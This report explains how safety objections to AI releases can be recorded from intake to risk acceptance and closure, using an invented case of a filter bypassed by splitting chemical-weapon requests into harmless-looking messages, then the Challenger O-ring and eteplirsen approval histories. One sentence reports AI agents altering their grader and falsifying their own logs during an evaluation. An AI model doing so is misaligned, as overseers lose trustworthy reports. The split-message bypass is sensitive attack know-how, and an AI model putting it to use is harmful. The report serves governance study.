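# Safety decision records in AI releases: from a staff objection to risk acceptance and closure

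## What a safety decision record is and how AI releases are decided

A safety decision record is the set of linked entries that an organisation keeps about one safety objection, from the day somebody raises it to the day the organisation decides that it needs no more work. A safety objection is a reason, stated by a member of staff or a tester, why an AI model should not be trained further, used or released as planned. Space agencies and drug regulators kept similar records long before there were AI models to release. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) began to publish rules for handling severe risks only in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. These rules set out how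 a company intends to decide, whereas a decision record is evidence of how it decided in one case.

### One objection, six steps

In an invented example, a company plans to release a model in three weeks. It has added a filter, a second program that reads what users ask and blocks requests for help with chemical weapons. A tester splits each of 200 such requests into a dozen harmless-looking messages and sends them one at a time. Thirty of the requests get through. She writes that the company should not release the model with the filter as it is.

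The first step is *intake*, in which somebody enters her objection in the register, the single numbered list where the company keeps every objection and its current status. The entry gives the date, the version of the model and her own words, so that people who were not in the room can find out what she objected to and when. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record every consequential decision before acting on it, and they warn about real challenges that the company logs only afterwards. The date matters because a late entry shows that people heard the dissent, but not whether it could have changed anything.

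The next step is *assignment to a risk owner*, the named person who must see that somebody deals with the objection by a set date. Here an outsider would ask whose job it was. The term is already in use, and METR quotes a commitment by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to designate risk owners. In the invented case, the job goes to the head of the filter team, who gets ten days. She is the right person to fix the filter, but she should not decide whether the fix is good enough, because she would be judging her own work.

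*Remediation* is the change that removes or reduces the risk, together with the evidence that it worked. The filter team rebuilds the filter so that it reads the whole conversation instead of one message at a time. The tester then repeats her 200 attempts, and 4 get past the filter. Outsiders want to know what changed and how anyone knows that it helped, so "we have improved the filter" is incomplete without the test results.

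Then somebody has to write the *statement of residual risk*, which tells the outsider what is still wrong after remediation. Four in 200 is 2%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The statement should include that uncertainty. It should also say that the tester wrote every message in English, so nobody knows how well the filter handles other languages. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

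*Acceptance or refusal* is up to the accepting authority, the person or body entitled to accept a risk of that size for the organisation. A refusal holds back the release or sends the problem back for more work. A risk acceptance is a signed decision to go ahead with the stated residual risk, with reasons, conditions and an expiry date. Here the chief scientist signs. The model may go only to vetted business customers, and staff will check every day for split-up requests. The acceptance expires after 60 days, and the team must test five more languages by then. An outsider should be able to tell from this entry who accepted what risk, why and for how long. OpenAI makes a similar commitment to document why it considers the risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", though such conditions are easier to overlook than an expiry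 date.

A waiver is permission to go ahead even though a requirement is not met. It differs from a risk acceptance, but the two often occur together. If the company's own rules had allowed no more than 1% of such requests through, the chief scientist would have needed a waiver as well. The record should then show that she had set a rule aside.

The last step is *closure*, the decision, based on criteria set beforehand, that the objection needs no more work. Accepting a risk does not close the objection, so the tester's objection is still open on release day even though the chief scientist has accepted the 2%. It closes when the results of the tests in other languages are in and live checks have stayed under an agreed rate for 60 days. An outsider will want to know why the objection was closed. If nobody wrote down the criteria at the start, the company can close it at any time without contradicting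 its records.

All of this depends on an audit trail, an unaltered history of every entry and change, showing who made each one and when. Without one, somebody could change the 30 to a 4, and a later reader would conclude that the filter had worked from the beginning.

### The path to release

Risk management in other industries has a settled outline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into five stages: planning (which includes setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable), identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them against those criteria, and reducing them until they are acceptable. AI companies follow roughly this outline but use their own terms.

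A company tests its model during and after training, both for what it can do and for how it behaves. It compares the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it has promised stronger protection; METR found these in nine of the twelve policies. If the model has reached one, the company adds safeguards, such as filters, limits on who may use the model, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A group of internal reviewers reads the evidence on abilities and safeguards, judges the residual risk and makes a recommendation. Executives decide, and the board or one of its committees watches over the process. At OpenAI, for instance, a Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lays down. (That text dates from April 2025, and eWeek's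 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version.)

An AI release happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes research inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment, and external deployment. Each move from one stage to the next can serve as a release gate, a point at which the model goes no further until it meets stated conditions. A tester may object at any gate or earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. They want the record to start before the launch meeting and cover the earlier decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

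The companies differ over who makes the final decision. In METR's collection, Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates decide. At Naver, the Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee does. Meta assigns the decision to "a leadership team", without naming a post. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave Meta's process for go/no-go decisions a respectable 75% but recommended more detail on who makes the decisions and when.

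The gap goes beyond Meta. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI, found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. If a company has never said who may accept a risk of a given size, nobody can check whether the person who signed a decision record was entitled to sign it.

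Research has not filled the gap either. Ziosi and colleagues list open problems in both risk acceptance and deployment decisions. To keep their survey manageable, they leave out recording and reporting, although most risk-management standards include them.

### Four documents that resemble a decision record

If the company in the invented case releases its model, there may be four other documents that each cover part of what happened with the filter.

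The public will see the system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a model. In it the company might write that the filter stops 98% of requests spread over several messages. That figure is accurate, but a reader would not learn that it had been 85% two weeks earlier, that a tester had asked the company to hold the release, or that the chief scientist had accepted the risk from the other 2% for 60 days. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes the system card as a compression of the internal file and warns that a reader may see the outcome but not how the evidence led to it. Compression is reasonable in a public document, and parts of this file would help an attacker, but it is a mistake to treat the card as the full file.

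A safety case is harder to tell apart from a decision record because both give reasons. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented model, the argument would be roughly that the filter stops most attempts, daily checks catch many of the rest, and vetted customers have little motive to try, so the risk is tolerable. A good safety case would address the split-message attack as evidence against its conclusion, but it could still leave out who raised the attack, whether she thought the answer adequate, and who made the decision.

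It is also unclear whether the people who decide have absorbed the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that safety cases risk becoming detached from the understanding that a responsible decision needs, partly because the pace of work leaves less time for scrutiny and partly because AI tools now produce documents that read coherently with no human understanding behind them. It proposes making the decision-maker's own understanding explicit and open to assessment. That understanding belongs in the decision record because the argument can be sound whether or not the chief scientist has followed it. Full safety cases for frontier AI are still largely an ambition, and in September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

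An incident report exists only if something goes wrong. If a customer extracts instructions for a nerve agent, investigators will look for the root cause, scope and impact, as OpenAI's framework directs. They might correctly conclude that the filter missed a request in Portuguese. But unless they also open the register, they won't discover that the company had known for a month that nobody had tested Portuguese. If no customer ever tries to extract the instructions, there will be no incident report, even though the company ran the same risk.

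The technical log is the most detailed of the four but contains the least information about the decision. In it, the system automatically records each message, filter score and time stamp as it runs. The log includes all 30 of the tester's successful attempts, but not her judgement that 30 was too many or anyone's reply. Logs also need protection from the systems whose activity they track. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) altered the program that graded them during an evaluation and falsified their own activity logs. The researchers conclude that the system monitoring an agent, never the agent itself, should write the agent's log.

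### Broken rules and unacceptable risks

Staff worried about a model may be making either of two different complaints. The first is that someone broke a rule. Suppose the company's rules require testing the filter on 200 split-up requests before release, and the filter must let through fewer than 5% of them. If the filter team ran 120 tests and reported 200, it broke a rule. An investigator can establish this by comparing what the team did with what the rule requires, and the team can fix it by running the missing tests or getting a waiver.

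Now suppose the team ran all 200 and measured 2%. Everyone has followed the rules, but the tester still objects, because 2% of a very large number of requests is a lot when the subject is nerve agents, or because she thinks 5% was a bad choice. An investigator has no rule to check her objection against. Someone entitled to accept the risk has to judge it and give reasons.

Companies have built clearer channels for reporting broken rules than for raising objections that don't allege a violation. In METR's collection, OpenAI invites employees to raise potential violations of its policy or concerns "about its implementation", and promises to track and investigate them. In a version of its policy that has since been replaced, Anthropic offered an anonymous way to report noncompliance, and separately asked internal teams for feedback on its safety reports. Microsoft's channel covers concerns about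 AI governance more generally.

When an objection to the risk goes through a channel built for violations, the investigator checks the rules, finds that everyone followed them and closes the report with "no violation found". The finding is accurate, but nobody has decided whether 2% is acceptable. Managers also make the opposite mistake when they treat a skipped test as a difference of opinion about risk, debate it, accept the risk and never run the test. An objection that both disputes the risk and reports a violation should get two entries in the register, because resolving one does not resolve the other.

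### Tracing in both directions

This suggests a test for any AI release, rocket launch or drug approval, which is whether an outsider could trace an objection to the decision and, starting from the decision, find every objection.

A reviewer can trace a decision forwards from an objection or backwards from the release, and each direction catches failures that the other misses. Working forwards, she follows the tester's complaint through the owner, the fix and the residual risk to the chief scientist's signature. If the trail stops at "passed to the filter team", the company may have dropped the matter, or someone may have settled it in a conversation that nobody recorded. But she can only follow an objection that she already knows about. Working backwards, she starts from the release decision and checks which objections were open that day and what the chief scientist knew of them. A company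 that handled the tester's objection well would still fail this check if three others never reached the chief scientist.

The backward question is hard to answer because it covers every objection. A reviewer can't tell from the list attached to a decision whether it is complete or includes only the objections that somebody chose to attach. The reviewer needs something to compare the list with, such as an unbroken run of register numbers or the testers' recollections.

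A decision can pass the test and still be a bad one. The chief scientist may have been wrong about the 60 days, in which case the trail will lead to her mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which means that somebody has to explain the decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can have consequences. A record provides only the first. They would judge the named person on the decision rather than its outcome, asking for instance whether she answered the warning in writing.

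The result also depends on who the outsider is. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an independent supervisor read the full record and give the public a summary, with objectors' names withheld so that junior staff can object without reprisal. A release could then pass for the supervisor and fail for a newspaper reader. An outside reviewer here means a person or body not under the developer's management that examines the record, such as an auditor, an evaluator or a regulator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four such bodies, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it calls "deep access" to its internal models and systems. OpenAI's examples of this access include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with the engineers responsible. The examples do not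 include staff objections or release decisions, though an assessor could presumably ask the engineers about them.

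## The Challenger O-rings: a problem closed before it was fixed

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had objected to the joint's design since 1977, and from 1984 NASA tracked damage to it in a problem-reporting system. Five days before the launch, somebody marked the problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it.

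A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. Its members read NASA's memos, problem reports and review charts and questioned the people who had written them. An outsider can follow the objection almost entry by entry in the commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

### The joint and its rating

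Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The cases met at field joints, where the rim of one case fit into a groove in the other. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap.

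Thiokol had expected pressure to close the joint more tightly, but in a 1977 test the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. A gap that wide could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief, John Miller, signed memos to the same effect in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to either.

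NASA rated shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the crew or vehicle, and 1R meant the same but with a backup in place. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, even though the entry included a warning that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After more tests, Marshall changed the rating to 1 on 17 December 1982.

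The joint now broke a programme rule that flight systems must be able to end the mission successfully after a failure. NASA therefore needed a waiver, and L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983. The next shuttle lifted off a week later. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the waiver was approved so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied it.

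Some of the people who handled the waiver did not really believe the new rating. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, testified that he had expected two working seals except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Nobody recorded this expectation in the rating or the waiver. Most of the problem reports at Thiokol and Marshall also still carried the old label, 1R. The Rogers Commission found that the contractors who ran Marshall's tracking system listed the joint as 1R on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. A manager who read those reports would have concluded that the joint had a reliable backup, contrary to the waiver.

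### How damage became acceptable

NASA held flight readiness reviews at successive levels before every launch. The contractor certified its hardware to the project managers at Marshall (Level III). They reported to the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center (Level II), and he reported to the associate administrator for space flight at headquarters (Level I).

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in November 1981. The damage was 0.053 inches deep, the worst that inspectors ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody mentioned it at the Level I review for the next flight, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number.

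Marshall opened a problem report after a flight in February 1984 damaged another field joint. The entry under remedial action was "none required". An entry dated 8 March described the damage as "not a constraint to future launches", because Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held pressure in a laboratory test. The margin was about 5%, and the designers had never expected this kind of damage.

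In April 1984, NASA headquarters ordered Marshall to formally review how the joints sealed and set a deadline of 30 May. The shuttle flew eight times between that deadline and the final response, which came on 19 August 1985.

One of those flights, in January 1985, launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints. Thiokol's engineers prepared their most detailed analysis yet, and Marshall's managers heard an 18-page briefing which noted that cold made such leaks more likely. By the time the matter reached Level I on 21 February, the briefing had shrunk to a single chart. The chart described the risk as acceptable "because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for an April 1984 flight, which had accepted the same risk. It omitted temperature and relied on a backup that Marshall had officially ruled out in 1982.

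### One manager's constraint, waived six times

In June 1985 inspectors took apart a nozzle joint, where the booster's case meets its exhaust nozzle, from a flight that had launched in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches of material, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held but was also damaged.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded in July with a launch constraint. Marshall's rules defined this as an open problem that must be resolved before flight unless there is sufficient reason to think it will not recur, which makes it a release gate in this report's terms. The constraint covered the nozzle joint but not the field joints, one of which later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been so wrong for one joint, it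 was suspect for the other. He answered that he hadn't really thought about why he had left the field joint out. He then suggested that the field joint had never shown damage to a secondary ring, and that a stronger leak check already protected it.

Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. In his account, the constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the readiness review and showing that it was still within past experience. This was a much weaker test than Marshall's definition set, because every damaged ring added to that experience. Mulloy alone was also responsible for imposing the constraint, judging whether the programme had met it and lifting it. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but Marshall did not. Neither Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, nor Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at Level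 I, knew of the constraint or the waivers.

Meanwhile, Thiokol's engineers were becoming more worried. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to his vice president on 31 July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force in August. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, a manager at the company, began a report on the task force's progress with "HELP!" and wrote that his colleagues were delaying the work "by every possible means".

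### Closed because somebody asked

Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer on the task force, told the Commission that engineers normally closed a problem only after making a correction and verifying that it worked. But on a call in December 1985, he heard that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. On 6 December Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including tests that Thiokol had not yet carried out. Four days later his superior, Allan McDonald, sent the request to Marshall but noted that a full solution was still some time away. When Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, he said it was "because I was asked to do it."

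Staff at Marshall entered "contractor closure received" on the problem reports on 18 December and "problem is considered closed" on 23 January 1986. Mulloy and a colleague testified that both entries were mistakes. They said they had rejected the request, and that the constraint was still in force and had been waived for Challenger as well. But the Commission concluded that Challenger flew "without any record of a waiver, or even of an explicit constraint".

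Mulloy also said the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review because the problem had been mistakenly closed. The dates only partly support him. The Rogers Commission puts the Level I review on 15 January, eight days before the final closure entry, though the December entry could have misled the quality staff who told reviewers which problems were open. But the constraint is also missing from the briefing papers for earlier flights, when the problem was plainly open, so the reviewers had not heard of it even before the false closure.

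### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together that afternoon, and in the evening they presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature at any previous launch.

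The engineers argued that cold rubber is stiff and slow to follow moving metal. In bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The worst leak in a field joint had also come on the coldest flight. But someone on the call pointed out that gas had got past a ring at 75°F too. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

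The managers had better evidence available that night, but they looked only at flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. Twenty-four flights is a small sample, but it agrees with the bench tests, and Challenger's joints would be at about 31°F, far colder than on any of those flights.

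Mulloy disputed the recommendation, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. Lund later explained that Marshall usually made Thiokol show that the boosters were ready, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

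Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed and faxed it. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw the fax at about five in the morning. He testified that he had thought the two organisations were unanimous, and that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the launch.

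Reinartz decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had advised him to alert Aldrich. When Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. No safety official took part in the teleconference, because nobody had thought to invite one.

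### Did the managers follow the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying these documents. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure to launch. In the pattern she described, people officially acknowledge a sign of danger, review the evidence, decide that the risk is acceptable, and launch. When the shuttle comes back safely, they judge the next sign of danger against experience that now includes the accepted damage. She called this the normalisation of deviance. No single step has to look reckless to the people taking it, even though the end point would have horrified them at the start.

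The O-ring papers fit this account well. The reviewers in February 1985 cited a 1984 review, and Mulloy compared each new scar with earlier ones. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, had already called much the same reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette".

The opposing view is that managers broke the rules or went around them. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission as arguing that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. The strongest evidence is that Marshall did not report the launch constraint, although a written rule required it to. The 1983 waiver also bypassed the formal control board, though the board's representatives signed it. The Commission described a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems and resolve them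 internally.

Mulloy argued in his defence that the teleconference had resolved a Level III matter, with no launch criterion violated and no waiver needed. He had some grounds for this, because in March 1983, the same month as the O-ring waiver, the programme had reduced what Level III had to report to Level II and dropped flight safety problems from the list. The Rogers Commission complained that the remaining requirements were scattered across many documents and that people disagreed about which applied. But Level III was still required to report launch constraints, and nobody did so.

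Vaughan's explanation seems right for the long series of acceptances, and the opposing view seems right about the constraint. The two lead to different remedies. If managers hid the problem, a reviewer needs access to the full file and the power to compel answers. If they gradually got used to it, access may not be enough, because each acceptance in the file will have a reason and a signature. Some people at headquarters did see much of the file, in a briefing from Thiokol and Marshall on 19 August 1985 that gave a full history of the erosion and concluded that it was "safe to continue flying". The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

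To reveal this kind of drift, a record has to compare each new measurement with the original requirement (here, no erosion at all) as well as with the last accepted value. It should also show how many times people have already accepted the same risk, and on what new evidence. An expiry date helps only if people have to justify the acceptance again to renew it. Mulloy's constraint came up for decision before every flight, and he waived it every time.

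### NASA's later rules, and Starliner

NASA now has a written procedure for the kind of disagreement that Thiokol's managers settled in private. The August 2021 edition of NPR 7120.5, the agency's procedural requirements for spaceflight programmes, lets a team member agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. After a representative of each side approves it, the document goes to the next level of management for a decision, and the level above that is notified. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. Management must document its decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal, all the way to NASA's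 administrator.

The same rules require several people to agree to any risk to human life. The programme or project manager formally accepts the risk. Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or health outside the manager's chain of command, must concur. The people who will bear the risk, or somebody who speaks for them, must consent. In 1986 this would have meant explaining the O-rings to the astronauts. Their chief, John Young, later called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

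These rules would have made it much harder to keep Aldrich from learning about the teleconference. But the dissent procedure starts only when somebody asks for it, and someone who takes the second choice, to disagree but go along, need not file a formal dissent. Boisjoly might well have made that choice, since he testified that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide.

The 2021 rules were in force when NASA flew two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024. Thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and the spacecraft lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. NASA extended the mission from the planned 8 to 14 days to 93, then brought the capsule home empty. The astronauts returned in another spacecraft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA (2026) released an investigation that attributed the problems to leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns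 as well as hardware, and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to The Space Review, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was decision-making and leadership, "not hardware".

Some findings about Starliner closely resemble the O-ring case. Isaacman (2026) wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that engineers had never fully understood a thruster risk from Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights and that corrective actions from the first of those flights were incomplete, so the justification for flying a crew was inadequate. He also described schedule pressure and decision fatigue after more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, and said witnesses believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

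In discussing dissent, the management scholar Roberto (2026) highlighted the investigators' statement that leaders at NASA's commercial crew programme and at Boeing had conveyed "a posture of risk acceptance", which divided the joint team. Isaacman wrote that while the astronauts were still in orbit, disagreement over how to bring them home deteriorated into unprofessional conduct.

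## The approval of eteplirsen: a dispute published in full

A presidential commission published NASA's O-ring papers after a fatal accident. In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a similar file itself when it approved eteplirsen (brand name Exondys 51), which Sarepta Therapeutics had developed for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA's review team had unanimously recommended against approval, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, who ran the office in charge of the review, then appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf.

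Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, had to advise Califf on the appeal. *Summary Review* (Borio, 2016) describes how the drug centre handled the dispute, and the same file contains Woodcock's decision and Unger's review.

### What the trials measured

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence and often die in their twenties or thirties. Eteplirsen makes muscle cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions, so they can produce a shortened but partly working protein. About 13% of patients have mutations suited to this approach.

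Woodcock and Unger disagreed about accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on a stand-in measure, here dystrophin, before anyone has shown that patients do better. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must run further trials to confirm that benefit.

Sarepta's main trial enrolled twelve boys. For 24 weeks, four took a placebo and eight took one of two doses of the drug. Then all twelve took the drug. In 2013 the investigators published an article claiming that about half of the boys' muscle fibres contained dystrophin after 48 weeks, but they had counted a fibre as positive even if the stain was barely visible. FDA inspectors, including Unger, visited the hospital laboratory in May 2014. They learned that a single technician had read the faint images on an old monitor in a room with windows, and had to stop around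 midday because of the light. Three pathologists later re-read the images without knowing when each sample was taken. They found a nominally significant increase at the lower dose and none at the higher one.

Another test, the Western blot, measures how much of the protein a sample contains. After 180 weeks, eleven of the boys averaged 0.93% of the normal amount. Only two had usable samples from before treatment, and the later samples came from a different muscle, so the reviewers couldn't tell how much of the 0.93% was due to the drug.

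Sarepta then tested samples taken from the same muscle before and after 48 weeks of treatment in another trial, Study 301. In the twelve patients with usable results, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the analysts treated readings too low to measure reliably. Eight of the twelve gained 0.25% or less, and only one gained more than 1%.

Woodcock and Unger accepted that Study 301 was sound and that the drug raised dystrophin. They disagreed about whether such a small rise was reasonably likely to help patients. No regulation defines "reasonably likely", so the dispute was about judgement rather than a broken rule.

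### The argument over 0.3%

In his appeal in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, Unger (2016) argued that the rise in dystrophin was too small to matter. Experts on the disease had proposed about 10% of normal as the minimum for a measurable benefit. Dystrophin is a structural protein, he argued, so a trace of it would not help as a trace of an enzyme might. He compared the effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch of snow from a pavement covered by ten inches. The drug had also failed its test of walking distance at 24 weeks and again at 48, and after about three and a half years the reviewers could not distinguish the treated boys' decline from that of untreated patients.

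Woodcock answered that nobody had established a minimum. She believed the 10% figure came from staining tests, which gave readings about ten percentage points higher than Western blots. She also cited a study in which patients with certain mutations kept walking about two years longer than others, possibly because they naturally made traces of dystrophin. Even a six-month delay could matter a great deal to a boy and his family. Among the boys in the main trial who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined more slowly on a scale of motor skills.

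Unger warned against comparing dystrophin readings from different laboratories, which weakens both his own 10% figure and Woodcock's use of the literature. But even without a reliable threshold, Woodcock needed a reason to expect a benefit from a rise of 0.3%. Her evidence suggests that small amounts of dystrophin may matter, but it doesn't suggest that this amount does, and her correlation comes from only nine boys. Borio, who is a physician, also thought the data were inadequate. She pointed out that much higher doses had produced a far larger effect in animals, and saw this as a reason to test such doses in patients before approving one that barely worked.

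Unger seems to have had the better scientific case. Woodcock's strongest argument, which she made to the FDA's outside advisers, was that regulators work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails but often give little thought to the harm of refusing one that works. For patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, that harm can be extreme.

### From the objection to the ruling

Sarepta applied on 26 June 2015. Normally Unger's office would have made the decision. On 25 April 2016 the FDA put the evidence to a committee of outside advisers, who voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence of effectiveness. They also voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The votes did not bind the FDA, and the committee cast them before Sarepta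 had submitted the results of Study 301.

On 4 May Woodcock told the review team that she had reached a different conclusion, although she had not yet seen drafts of their final reviews. Unger and several colleagues urged her to wait for data from Study 301. On 3 June she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving the data if they showed a meaningful increase in dystrophin. The data arrived on 27 June and disappointed her too. On 5 July Unger asked her for an appeal to Califf.

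She signed her decision on 14 July. She approved the drug because she concluded that even low-level increases in dystrophin were reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and that a rare, fatal childhood disease with no available therapy justified flexibility.

The drug centre had two procedures for contesting a decision. The first passed a dispute up the chain of command to the centre's director, which didn't help Unger because his dispute was with the director, Woodcock. In the second, a panel advised the director, who then decided. The centre's ombudsman consulted Unger and Woodcock, who agreed to skip the panel because it could have taken another 50 business days and neither expected it to change her mind. Unger sent a 27-page appeal directly to the commissioner's office on 18 July.

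Unger asked for a fresh scientific review, but the agency's rules provided only for a review of procedure. A standing board chaired by Borio had to determine whether the centre had followed its processes, given Unger a chance to argue his case and considered the relevant evidence. Its members interviewed Unger, Woodcock, the ombudsman and a reviewer who asked for anonymity. On 8 August the board reported that Unger had been given an adequate opportunity to argue his case and that Woodcock had considered the evidence, so it advised Califf not to send the matter back to her. But it added that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific argument, and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". It encouraged Califf to examine the science himself or convene a panel of experts.

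Califf circulated a draft ruling in Woodcock's favour. According to *Exondys Approval*, a report in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, Unger disputed that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, and Borio complained that the draft played down how little dystrophin the drug produced. Pink Sheet reported that Califf deferred to Woodcock in his final ruling on 16 September, saying that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. The FDA announced the approval three days later.

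Califf later explained, in Pink Sheet's *Political Appointees Shouldn't Influence Approval Decisions, Califf Says*, that he had wanted to keep politics out of the decision. That is a good reason for a commissioner not to judge the science, but it was also a good reason to convene the panel. Unger's objection reached the head of the agency, but nobody outside the original dispute ruled on whether he was right. An appeal against an overruling needs to be decided by someone who is competent to judge the substance and has not already taken a side.

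### Woodcock's part in the review

Woodcock told the board that she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014, before Sarepta applied. She directed the review team to join her in between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. The anonymous reviewer described these meetings as "intimidating". The board concluded that her involvement appeared to have "upended the typical review and decision-making process" and feared that she had discouraged scientific debate.

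The responses to her draft decision support that fear. She sent it to the review team on 11 July, and three people replied within two days. Only John Jenkins, Unger's immediate superior, criticised her findings in any detail. The anonymous reviewer knew the scientific literature she cited and could have commented on it at length, but kept quiet because she seemed to have made up her mind.

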